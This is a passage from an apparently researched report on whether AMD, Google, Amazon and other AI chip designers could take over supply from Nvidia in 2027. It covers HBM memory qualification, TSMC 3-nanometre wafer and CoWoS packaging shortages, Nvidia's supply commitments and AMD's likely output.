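| Idaho 2 | Micron | extra capacity beyond 2028 |

Micron gave the Idaho dates to investors in September 2025, when it was still preparing its New York site. It has since increased its spending, and plans to invest about $25 billion in the six months to the end of February 2027 and more in the following six. But most of the increase will pay for buildings, which will not produce memory until 2028 or later.

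SK Hynix's M15X is the only factory in the table sure to add much HBM in the twelve months after buyers decide to leave Nvidia, but SK Hynix has already sold the HBM it expects to make in 2027. Micron's Idaho factory would come too late, because after it made its first wafers, Micron would have to stack the chips and get customers to approve them, and TSMC would have to package them. Memory from Idaho is therefore unlikely to reach a data centre before 2028.

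The memory makers are also wary of building too much, because shortages have often been followed by gluts. SK Hynix is building the factory shells at Yongin and M17 earlier than planned, but it will open the clean rooms in stages and install machines as demand requires. It has told investors that more factories do not necessarily mean more supply, because advanced memory needs more processing and each new generation of manufacturing technology adds fewer bits than earlier generations did.

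Samsung expects the shortage to continue in 2028, and SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Both companies gain if customers believe this, because customers who fear a shortage sign long contracts at high prices. But the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 fit the construction dates. The 2030 forecast is much less certain because it depends on AI spending continuing to grow and on how quickly SK Hynix and its competitors equip the factory buildings they are constructing now.

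### Why one stack cannot simply replace another

A chip designer cannot always use the HBM it is offered. The memory maker must first qualify each product with each accelerator, because a stack that passes every test at the memory factory can still overheat or lose data once it is in the package.

Samsung's experience with Nvidia shows how long it can take for new memory to pass a customer's tests. Samsung announced a twelve-layer stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, in February 2024. According to Korean press reports, it did not pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025, about nineteen months later. Earlier reports blamed heat and power consumption, which Samsung disputed. In the second quarter of 2025, when Nvidia was still buying most of the world's HBM, Samsung had only 15% of HBM revenue.

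AMD took the same type of memory, and by October 2025 Samsung was virtually the only supplier of twelve-layer HBM3E for its accelerators, according to Asia Business Daily. Memory that Nvidia has not approved may therefore still suit a rival, and Samsung's trouble probably made it easier for AMD to get supply for a time. AMD can't count on that now, because Samsung has plenty of other HBM customers.

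SK Hynix had a similar problem in 2026. TrendForce reported in June that the company was struggling to make HBM4's data signals meet its customer's requirements. This delayed full production until the third quarter, and SK Hynix moved some of its capacity to ordinary DRAM while it worked on the problem. By October it was shipping HBM4 on the schedule agreed with its main customer, with better yields than planned. The setback lasted months, compared with more than a year for Samsung's, but the wafers SK Hynix had used for ordinary DRAM could no longer be made into memory for accelerators.

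HBM4 makes qualification harder because customers want different speeds. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that Nvidia was aiming for about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, which memory makers found hard to reach at acceptable yields. HBM3E reached at most 9.6. 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* that Samsung's HBM4 runs at 11.7. A rival willing to accept slower memory could use stacks that miss Nvidia's target. 董 cites press reports that Nvidia has quietly lowered its own requirement, which may be shrinking that advantage.

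Stacks also differ in their base die, the bottom layer, which handles traffic between the memory and the logic die. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on its own 4-nanometre process. A maker can also build a base die to one customer's design, but stacks with that die would be of little use to anyone else, even if the DRAM above it were identical.

In June, Micron was shipping HBM4 in high volume for its lead customer's platform and had sent qualification samples to several other customers. Those customers could not safely plan a product around Micron's HBM4 until the tests were over.

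### How much memory each accelerator needs

A given supply of HBM can support more of some designers' accelerators than others. Epoch AI gives the figure for Nvidia's B300, the more powerful successor to the B200, and the other figures come from the designers' specifications.

| Accelerator | HBM | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | HBM3E |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | HBM4 |
| AMD MI350 series | 288 GB | HBM3E |
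| AMD MI455X (MI400 series) | 432 GB | HBM4 |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 GB | HBM3E |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | HBM3E |

The HBM3E in a million B300s would be enough for a million MI350s, 1.5 million TPUs or 2 million Trainium3s, if it had passed the tests for each of them. Each Trainium3 does less work than a B300, so 2 million of them would not provide twice as much computing. AMD's newest accelerator, the MI455X, would need the most memory per chip. A million MI455Xs take as much memory as 1.5 million Rubins, so a buyer who replaced Rubins with the same number of MI455Xs would make the shortage of HBM4 worse.

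Each generation of accelerators also tends to carry more memory. Chiam and colleagues note that AMD's memory per accelerator rises by 50% from the MI350 to the MI400 series, and that Amazon's Trainium3 and a coming version of Google's TPU use stacks of twelve memory chips, up from eight in their predecessors. If HBM output grew by 50% and every designer put 50% more into each accelerator, the number of accelerators would not grow.

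SK Hynix has confirmed that some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are now considering a switch from twelve-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones so that they can build more accelerators from a limited supply. If each accelerator has eight stacks, 9,600 DRAM chips are enough for 100 accelerators with twelve-layer stacks or 150 with eight-layer stacks. Each accelerator would have a third less memory, although SK Hynix says that the larger-capacity chips in HBM4E could make up much of the loss. AMD, Google and Amazon could make the same trade, but they would have to qualify the shorter stacks first, and customers would need more accelerators to hold large models.

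## Are packaging and memory still the tightest limits?

In 2025 a designer who wanted more logic dies could try to outbid a phone maker for them, but by March 2026 that was getting harder. That month, Chiam and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that wafers for TSMC's 3-nanometre process had become the main limit on accelerator production and that the packaging shortage was easing. If they are right, AMD could get all the packaging and HBM it asked for and still have too few logic dies to fill the packages.

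Logic wafers had been plentiful only a few years earlier. When the H100 was Nvidia's newest GPU, SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* reported that TSMC was using less than 70% of its 5-nanometre capacity because sales of phones, PCs and ordinary servers were weak. Nvidia had no trouble getting extra wafers.

### Why the designers now need the same wafers

TSMC began selling 3-nanometre chips in 2023, and at first most of them went into phones and PCs. AMD adopted the process early for its accelerators. Google followed in 2025, and Amazon and Nvidia in 2026.

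| Designer | Earlier accelerator | Newer accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | MI350: 3 nm | MI400 series: 2 nm for the computing dies, 3 nm for the others |
| Google | TPUv6: 5 nm | TPU v7 and v8: 3 nm |
| Amazon | Trainium2: 5 nm | Trainium3: 3 nm |
| Nvidia | Blackwell: 4NP, a version of 5 nm | Rubin: 3 nm |

Other AI chips moved to 3-nanometre silicon at the same time, including Nvidia's Vera processor, which sits beside the Rubin GPUs, and the newest network switches. Memory will also need some of these wafers. Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026), a summary of a note by the bank, says that TSMC is converting 10,000 to 20,000 wafers a month of older capacity to 3 nanometres to prepare for custom HBM base dies, which it expects to matter from 2028.

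Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips of all these kinds will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The figures come from their own model because TSMC does not publish the split. A rise from 60% to 86% would give AI chip designers 43% more wafers even if total output stayed flat. They could not repeat that gain, because taking every remaining wafer from phones and PCs would then add only 16%.

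TSMC was slow to respond to the AI boom, which began in late 2022. Its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Like the memory makers, it is now short of clean rooms, and it has to build more before it can install machines. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage to last another two years.

### Taking wafers from phones

In the meantime, extra wafers are most likely to come from phone makers. Expensive memory is raising the price of phones, and phone makers will need fewer processors if they sell fewer phones. Chiam and colleagues calculate what AI chip designers could do with the wafers this would free up. They estimate that phone makers will use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026.

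| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The bottom row implies 6.4 Rubins per wafer, so the 0.1 million in the top row is probably nearer 140,000 before rounding. Even 6.4 looks low, because a wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size a lithography machine can print, and a Rubin has two dies of roughly that size. If half the dies were faulty, the wafer would still yield 15 Rubins. Chiam and colleagues are probably also counting the silicon for the processors, switches and network chips that each GPU needs. If so, their estimate is a fair guide to how many complete systems the wafers could supply, but it understates the number of bare GPUs.

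The 700,000 extra Rubins would also need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, and the 1.5 million extra TPUs about 290 million. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply total HBM demand of roughly 4.3 billion gigabytes in 2026, so the larger transfer would raise demand by 5% to 7% and the smaller one by about 1%. Memory makers might supply the extra 1% through better yields. But they have sold nearly all their 2027 output, so supplying 5% to 7% more would mean giving some other customer less. Packaging is a smaller problem. If 15 Rubins fit on a CoWoS wafer, 700,000 of them would take about 4% of TSMC's 2026 packaging capacity.

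TSMC already favours AI customers over phone makers because AI customers buy larger dies and more complex packages and account for most of its growth. Phone makers can respond by selling old models for longer or by moving to the 2-nanometre process. This preference doesn't help AMD against Nvidia, because both are AI customers. TechNode's *TSMC faces broad 3nm capacity shortage fueling supply chain battle* (2026) described Amazon, Microsoft and the leading GPU and processor designers competing for the same wafers in March. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC works with customers to balance the supply of processors, GPUs and custom accelerators, which suggests that TSMC would decide who gets a wafer taken from a phone maker.

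### Is packaging really easing?

That is hard to believe given Wei's remarks in July, when he said packaging was holding back his customers' growth. Wang (2026) reported the same call under the headline *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. But Wei was answering a question about competition from Intel's packaging, and the shortage gave him a convenient reason not to mind a competitor.

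Wei also described a shortage of wafers. A Deutsche Bank analyst suggested that demand for 3-nanometre and more advanced chips was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the gap was actually much larger. Wei gave no number but called it "very big", according to TSMC's transcript. He said the bottleneck is sometimes wafer production and sometimes packaging and testing, and that TSMC moves money to wherever it appears. Test machines were also short, because some customers' newer products need more testing.

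Trade reports from the rest of the year describe the same two shortages. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) found bottlenecks in both 2- and 3-nanometre wafers and advanced packaging. In July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that shortages of both were sending customers to other chip factories and packagers. In September, Chen reported that 2- and 3-nanometre wafers and CoWoS packaging were all still in short supply.

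The two shortages persist together partly because TSMC plans its packaging and wafer capacity together. As Chiam and colleagues point out, TSMC gains nothing from packaging lines without logic dies to fill them, so it sizes its packaging to the wafers it expects to make. If either supply then differs from the plan, the scarcer of the two can change. Since March, TSMC has found more wafer capacity than expected. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who put second-quarter output at 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month. In August, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cited a Taiwanese report that TSMC would reach 180,000 a month two to three months early.

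If 60% of 180,000 3-nanometre wafers a month went to AI, they would need nearly 160,000 CoWoS wafers a month, by a rough calculation. Suppliers expect TSMC to end 2026 with capacity for somewhat more than 130,000. The calculation assumes about 1.5 CoWoS wafers for each logic wafer, based on a Morgan Stanley estimate reported by Wallstreetcn that two large projects, one by Amazon and OpenAI and one by Google and Broadcom, will use 652,000 logic wafers and 953,000 CoWoS wafers over their lifetimes. It overstates the need because some of the AI wafers become network chips and processors that may not use CoWoS, but it also leaves out Blackwell, which uses CoWoS but not 3-nanometre wafers.

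Morgan Stanley's own view seems to have changed. In April it expected TSMC to reach 160,000 to 170,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2027 and thought that would be enough. Suppliers now expect about 200,000, and the bank's mid-2026 demand forecast is higher still. Chiam and colleagues were right that wafers had become scarce, but they dismissed the packaging shortage too early.

### When the new wafer factories open

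TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target. It has made an exception for 3 nanometres, and on its October 2026 earnings call, as 张 reports, it gave these dates for volume production:

| Factory | Volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan, first new factory | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, further factory, announced in October | first half of 2028 |
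| Kumamoto, Japan, second factory | 2028 |

The Arizona date is slightly earlier than in April, when TSMC said only the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce. Neither TSMC nor the city of Tainan has disclosed how large the factory announced in October will be. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports its opening date but no capacity. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out from these dates how many accelerators the factories could supply.

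For buyers who decided to leave Nvidia in December 2026, only the first Tainan factory is likely to add any supply within twelve months, and a new factory starts with small volumes. Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator ships about 16 weeks after TSMC makes its logic dies. If the first Tainan factory finished its first wafers at the end of June 2027, the accelerators would ship in late October. Wafers finished in Arizona at the end of September would become accelerators in January 2028.

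Until then, TSMC is increasing output from its existing factories. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3-nanometre lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some manufacturing steps to other sites. It is also converting 5-nanometre machines to 3 nanometres. This reduces the capacity for making older TPUs and Trainiums, so it is harder for a rival to fall back on an older design.

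TSMC has set aside 70% to 80% of its 2026 capital budget, or $42 billion to $51 billion, for advanced processes. TechNode reported in June that the company also planned to raise 3-nanometre prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. Higher prices may lead a phone maker to give up some wafers, but they can't make new factories open sooner.

AMD partly avoids the limit on 3-nanometre supply by using the 2-nanometre process for the computing dies of its MI400 series, though the other dies still need 3-nanometre silicon. TSMC expects to more than double its annual 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, but phone makers are moving to that process too.

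### Substrates and electricity

The substrate, the base on which TSMC mounts each finished package, may be scarce too. The best substrates contain layers of an insulating film called ABF. In April, Morgan Stanley named ABF substrates and HBM as the real constraints on AI chips, according to Wallstreetcn. The shortage is unlikely to affect every designer equally. The bank was optimistic about 2027 substrate supply for MediaTek, which is developing a TPU with Google. It forecast that MediaTek would ship 2.5 million TPUs that year.

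Electricity matters less to a buyer's choice of chip, because a power shortage would slow purchases from Nvidia and its rivals alike. A neocloud that has power for Nvidia's GPUs could use it for AMD's instead, though it might have to change its racks and cooling. In January 2026, in remarks quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, Wei said cloud companies had told him that they began arranging power five or six years ago and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. By October TSMC's checks on American data centres also covered their power supply, and Wei called the results good. The cloud companies Wei cited were large, and a small neocloud may be much less prepared. Chiam and colleagues still count data centres and power among the major constraints on AI.

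### What a wafer shortage changes

More packaging capacity alone would do little for AMD. If an outside packager such as Amkor could package another 20,000 accelerators, AMD would still need TSMC to sell it more 3-nanometre wafers, which every large competitor is also asking for.

To get around the wafer shortage, a rival would have to take its logic die to Samsung or Intel. Tesla is having its AI5 and AI6 chips made by both Samsung and TSMC, so a large customer can use two manufacturers if it plans for them. Wei told analysts that switching takes about five years, because the customer has to learn the new process, make test chips, prepare capacity and build up production. He has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from switching, and a design already under way at Samsung would need less time. But a company that started now would have to redesign its logic die for the new process,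 and could not expect the resulting chip to replace many Nvidia chips in 2027.

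## If Nvidia lost orders, would its capacity pass to rivals?

Shortages of wafers, packaging and memory limit how many accelerators the whole industry can make, but they do not by themselves limit AMD's or Google's share of the total. If buyers turned away from Nvidia, TSMC would have fewer Nvidia GPUs to make, and rivals could use the released capacity (the wafers, packaging and memory meant for those GPUs) for their own chips.

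Nvidia uses so much packaging and memory that a modest move away from it could free enough of both for a large increase in rival chips. This is a serious objection to the idea that supply would hold rivals back. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to want 1.2 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, and a tenth of that, 120,000 wafers, is more than twice what AMD used in 2025. In 2025 Nvidia also took 69% of the world's HBM by value and AMD took 7%, so a tenth of Nvidia's share would have roughly doubled AMD's supply.

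A rival would get Nvidia's packaging and memory capacity only if Nvidia gave it up, its suppliers offered it to that rival, and the rival had a chip that could use it.

### Nvidia's unfilled orders

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers' forecasts implied growth of about 100%, and that supply would remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that year, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). In November Nvidia raised its forecast to 75%, according to Wheatley's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026).

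Suppose Nvidia's revenue is 100 this year, and next year customers want 200 but Nvidia can supply only 175. An eighth of the demand could disappear and Nvidia would still sell everything it could make. Nvidia expects about half of its data-centre business to come from outside the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. If those other customers also account for half of the demand, they would have to cancel a quarter of their orders before Nvidia had spare capacity. The foreign neoclouds that must use Fleet Intelligence are only part of that group.

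Morgan Stanley's forecasts suggest even more unmet demand. The bank expects customers to want 2.68 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, while TSMC's reported plans imply capacity for just under 2 million. If TSMC gave every customer the same fraction of what it wanted, Nvidia would get about 900,000 of its 1.2 million wafers. Nvidia could then lose orders for chips that need 300,000 wafers and still use its whole allocation, freeing none for rivals.

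Both calculations rely on forecasts that customers may have inflated. If customers had inflated their requests to Nvidia by 15%, true demand would be about 174 and there would be no queue. Nvidia also has a reason to tell investors that it could sell more than it can make. But its account fits what TSMC and the memory makers report about their own orders.

A GPU that a Malaysian neocloud refused could end up in an American data centre running OpenAI's models. The leading AI developers want more computing than their credit allows them to finance, and Nvidia is helping them borrow through partnerships with six investment firms that aim to raise over $500 billion. Amazon is another potential buyer. It designs its own chip, Trainium, but agreed in August to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by July 2028.

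Nvidia could also cut its prices. It expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, so a GPU that sells for $100 would cost it about $27.50. At a 20% discount it would still make about $52.50, whereas it would make nothing on capacity it gave back. It might also fear that TSMC would not return the capacity later.

Even if no capacity moved to rivals, buyers could still swap suppliers. For example, a neocloud might outbid Microsoft for AMD's accelerators, and Microsoft might then buy the Nvidia GPUs that the neocloud no longer wanted. AMD would make no more chips than before, so its output would limit how many neoclouds could switch.

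### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia has agreed to buy so much supply that giving it up could be expensive. Its commitments to suppliers grew more than fivefold in nine months.

| End of quarter | Nvidia's supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |

The first figure comes from Nvidia's commentary on that quarter's results, and Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress for the other two. She said the latest increase, $160 billion in three months, was "primarily for memory procurement". That increase is more than the value of all Micron's long-term contracts.

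The latest quarter for which Nvidia has filed a 10-Q, the quarterly report American regulators require, also ended in July. Nvidia missed the deadline for the next one after finding "material weaknesses" in its controls, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026) says Nvidia published a commentary and a supplement in the meantime. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts commitments at $390 billion for the October quarter. That total may include more than supply, so it may not show a rise from $279 billion.

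Even July's $279 billion in commitments is large next to Nvidia's sales. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter and a gross margin of about 75%, so the goods it sold cost about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than nine quarters. Nvidia will use them up faster if it grows as planned, and Kress told analysts that the largest commitments fall in the first three years.

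A third-party summary, *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, lists $3.5 billion of prepayments for supply and capacity, only about 7% of Nvidia's commitments that quarter. The amount is probably much higher now, because memory makers now ask for deposits.

The cancellation terms of individual contracts are not public, but Nvidia evidently cannot always cancel without paying. The same summary lists $2.77 billion that Nvidia owed, or expected to owe, for purchases beyond its needs. If Nvidia must pay for memory even when it doesn't use it, it is better off building GPUs and selling them at any price that covers the remaining costs. With a large commitment, Nvidia is therefore more likely to cut prices than to release capacity.

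Some suppliers are building capacity that only Nvidia can use. Nvidia announced in November that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Production will begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have all the extra capacity by the third quarter of 2028. If Nvidia's orders fell, AMD could not simply claim that capacity, and Kinsus would presumably need Nvidia's consent to sell it to anyone else.

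### Who would choose the next customer

If Nvidia gave up wafers or packaging capacity, TSMC would decide who got them next. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" because a customer can get more 3-nanometre wafers only if another gives some up, until TSMC builds more factories.

TSMC publishes no rules for how it would reallocate Nvidia's capacity. Its checks on customers' data centres might help AMD, because a neocloud that switched from Nvidia to AMD would already have a building and power.

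AMD would still have to compete with TSMC's other customers for any capacity Nvidia gave up. Morgan Stanley forecasts that customers other than Nvidia will want 1.48 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, with AMD accounting for 36% of that. If Nvidia gave up 120,000 wafers and TSMC divided them in proportion to demand, AMD would get about 43,000. Some of the rest would go into processors and network chips.

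TSMC has reasons to help both Nvidia and its rivals. Nvidia is its largest packaging customer, and TSMC might let it keep an unused slot for a few months to protect the relationship. But TSMC has more bargaining power if several large customers compete for its output. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported in October that supply-chain sources saw TSMC asserting that power more openly. Nvidia may therefore have less influence over where its former capacity goes than its size suggests.

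Memory makers could also use the released wafers for ordinary DRAM, as SK Hynix did with some of its capacity during its trouble with HBM4. Some of the HBM capacity that Nvidia gave up could therefore stop being used for accelerators.

### What a rival could reuse

AMD could not use Nvidia's finished dies or the wafers already in production, because TSMC prints each design with its own set of masks. Interposers and substrates are also specific to one package. A rival could use only future production time and any general-purpose materials that fit its own chip.

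| What Nvidia gives up | Could a rival use it? | Estimated wait until extra accelerators ship |
|---|---|---|
| Finished dies, interposers and substrates | No | |
| Future 3 nm wafers | Yes, with a finished 3 nm design | about 4 months |
| Future 4NP wafers | For older designs, or after conversion to 3 nm | 4 months to over a year |
| Packaging time, same CoWoS variant | Yes | about 2 months, with dies and HBM on hand |
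| Packaging time, another CoWoS variant | After TSMC converts the line | 5 to 14 months |
| HBM that the rival has approved | Yes | about 2 months |
| HBM that the rival has not approved | After testing | several months to nearly 2 years |
| Test machines | Mostly, with new fixtures and software | up to 3 months |

The waits of two and four months are based on Epoch AI's figures for production lags, and the range for unapproved HBM is based on the experience of SK Hynix and Samsung. The other figures are rough estimates. The steps can overlap, so the total delay depends more on the slowest step than on the sum of all the steps.

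The packaging estimate assumes that TSMC needs three to twelve months to convert a line and that packaged chips ship two months later. All CoWoS variants share many steps, so if TSMC already has the machines for the steps that differ, it mainly has to adjust and qualify the line. If it has to order machines, delivery alone takes six to nine months.

To convert a CoWoS-L line to CoWoS-S, TSMC would also need large silicon interposers. These may be easier to find than other inputs because Nvidia now needs fewer of them. The bank Nomura expected Nvidia to cut its 2025 CoWoS-S orders by up to 80%, including orders at UMC, another Taiwanese chipmaker. UMC may have since found other uses for that capacity.

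A rival could instead redesign its package for CoWoS-L. The new masks, samples and tests would probably take about a year. Moving the logic die from one TSMC process to another would take even longer.

Test machines are the easiest to share. One machine can test many designs, but each design needs its own sockets, probe cards (which make contact with the die) and software. A rival that already ships accelerators has these and would mostly need more copies.

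The released inputs may also not match what rivals' chips need. Blackwell uses 4NP wafers and HBM3E, while Rubin uses 3-nanometre wafers and HBM4. AMD's MI350, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all combine 3-nanometre wafers with HBM3E. Cancelled Blackwell orders would release the right memory for these chips but none of the scarce 3-nanometre wafers, and cancelled Rubin orders would release the wafers but not the memory. AMD's MI455X uses HBM4, but its computing dies need 2-nanometre wafers.

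A rival might combine wafers from cancelled Rubins with memory from cancelled Blackwells. Suppose Nvidia gave up both on 1 January 2027, and TSMC and the memory makers offered them to Google that day. If Google had already approved the memory and TSMC had a suitable packaging line free, the first extra TPUs could ship in late April. If TSMC had to convert a line first, they would ship in late August after a six-month conversion, or in late February 2028 after a twelve-month one. Racks would take longer in each case.

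### Past transfers

Chip designers have taken over capacity released by others before, but in the best-documented case the capacity went to Nvidia. In early 2025 Morgan Stanley reported that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity because demand for their chips had weakened. Nvidia asked TSMC to convert it to CoWoS-L for the GB300A, a Blackwell product. Saleem's summary of the bank's note on the hardware site Wccftech is undated, but it treats Nvidia's 2025 orders as still to come.

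Saleem doesn't say how many wafers were involved or how long the conversion took. Morgan Stanley expected a slight increase in GB300A production later that year, so it presumably thought TSMC would need months rather than years. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, CoWoS-S stock was still building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L was scarce, so conversion had not ended the mismatch about half a year after the request.

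This case supports part of the objection, since TSMC could apparently reuse capacity that AMD and Broadcom no longer needed. But Nvidia had a product waiting, and its rivals had spare capacity. For capacity to move from Nvidia to its rivals, Nvidia would need to have more than it could use.

Export controls on China come closer to that situation. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, according to its results for the July quarter (Nvidia, 2025), but the chips it could not sell were of no use to AMD.

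The restriction may also have freed some CoWoS-S capacity, but rivals do not seem to have taken much of it. AMD's use of CoWoS barely rose in 2025. That is weak evidence about what would happen now, because AMD's accelerators were selling poorly that year.

By the July quarter of 2026, sales of H200s to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Kress said its forecast included none, according to FactSet's transcript. Nvidia's total revenue in the October quarter was still 103% higher than a year earlier. It had lost most of a major market and found other buyers for the capacity. However, most of the Chinese buyers could not turn to AMD's best chips, because the export controls covered those too. The case therefore shows how readily Nvidia fills a gap in its orders, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a rival could use capacity that Nvidia gave up.

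Chiam and colleagues report that when the United States was about to license H200 sales to China, Nvidia went to an outside packager, Amkor, to package those chips. Nvidia's lines at TSMC were already busy. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES report that Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's capacity, before counting any H200 orders from China. The H200 uses CoWoS-S, and Nvidia apparently preferred paying Amkor to having TSMC convert CoWoS-L lines back to CoWoS-S. Nvidia may have chosen Amkor only because it was available sooner, but a rival that needed CoWoS-S would face the same choice.

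In September 2026, Amazon's chip unit was reported to have obtained extra 3-nanometre capacity, which is the nearest example of a rival gaining supply. TSMC can evidently move wafers between customers within a year, but Amazon's gain does not show that Nvidia had given up any capacity.

### After the first year

Capacity that Nvidia gives up is likely to matter more from 2028. By then, suppliers will have renegotiated some allocations, Nvidia will have used up part of its current commitments, and rivals will have had time to design packages for TSMC's existing lines. If Nvidia's forecasts fell while AMD's rose, TSMC could plan new lines around AMD's needs from the start and would have less to convert.

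Nvidia's capacity could pass to rivals sooner if so many buyers left that Nvidia couldn't find other customers to replace them, or if demand for AI computing fell generally. A general fall would also shorten the wait for AMD's and Google's chips, so the remaining buyers would find it easier to switch even if none of Nvidia's capacity changed hands.

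## How much more could AMD, Google, Amazon and other designers ship?

If Nvidia gives up little capacity in 2027, buyers who leave it will depend on the chips its rivals have already arranged to make, many of which have buyers. A neocloud looking for a replacement needs uncommitted output, meaning accelerators that a designer expects to make but has not promised to anyone. No designer publishes its uncommitted output, so it has to be estimated from sales figures, contracts and what managers tell investors.

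Who can get the chips also matters. AMD sells its accelerators, and Google, which used to only rent out its TPUs, has recently begun to sell them too. Amazon still offers Trainium only through its cloud, while Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI design accelerators mainly for their own use.

### AMD

AMD began shipping its newest accelerator, the MI455X, in volume in the third quarter of 2026 (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). The chip goes into Helios, a rack of 72 accelerators that competes with Nvidia's racks. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle are running the first racks.

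AMD does not say how many accelerators it ships, but its revenue implies an upper limit. Its data-centre business took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter from accelerators and server processors together. AMD expects accelerator revenue to overtake processor revenue only in the fourth quarter, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), so accelerators brought in less than about $4.25 billion in the third. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is at most 170,000 accelerators. AMD's accelerator revenue was also less than 4% of Nvidia's revenue in its October quarter.

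AMD told investors in November that it expects total revenue to rise by more than 80% in 2027 and server-processor revenue to double. It also expects accelerator sales to grow faster than it had forecast three months earlier, because customers had expanded their plans and AMD had obtained more supply.

Much of AMD's extra CoWoS packaging is for server processors rather than AI chips. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives an analyst's estimate of how many wafers AMD's new server processor, Venice, will need. The article's totals for AMD match Morgan Stanley's, so its split between Venice and AI chips probably comes from the same forecast.

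| AMD's CoWoS demand, in wafers | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Venice processors | 50,000 | 270,000 |
| Accelerators and everything else | 80,000 | 260,000 |
| Total | 130,000 | 530,000 |

Without Venice, AMD's demand roughly triples, instead of quadrupling, from the 55,000 wafers that Epoch AI estimates AMD's accelerators used in 2025.

Two rough estimates suggest that AMD could supply about 1 million to 1.6 million accelerators in 2027. Kovar reports that AMD's customers plan to install about 3 gigawatts of its systems that year. An accelerator draws perhaps 2 to 3 kilowatts, including its share of the processors, networking and cooling, so 3 gigawatts would be 1 million to 1.5 million accelerators. The second estimate uses the packaging forecast. If eight MI455Xs fit on a CoWoS wafer, 260,000 wafers would hold about 2.1 million. TSMC looks able to meet only about three-quarters of all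 the packaging demand forecast for 2027, and a proportional cut would leave AMD with about 1.6 million. Both estimates use guessed inputs, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

Memory supply could keep AMD below that. At 432 gigabytes each, 1 million to 1.5 million MI455Xs would need HBM equal to 10% to 15% of the industry's total demand in 2026. AMD took about 7% of HBM by value in 2025.

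#### Who has already claimed AMD's chips

OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several years, and Meta agreed to the same amount in February 2026. Both planned to start with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. These two customers alone could take up four years of AMD's output at the 2027 rate of 3 gigawatts a year. Oracle ordered 50,000 accelerators of the same generation, and LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer due in the second half of 2027, will use a related model, the MI430X.

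OpenAI and Meta also have an unusual reason to take delivery, because AMD gave each of them warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, which they earn partly by buying the accelerators. A neocloud trying to outbid OpenAI for a batch of MI455Xs would have to offset the value of those shares to OpenAI as well.

An analyst asked Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, whether customers would have the money and land to install the 3 gigawatts. Su said AMD had planned the deployments with the customers and that "we know where the GPUs are going". AMD has evidently matched most of its planned 2027 output to particular data centres.

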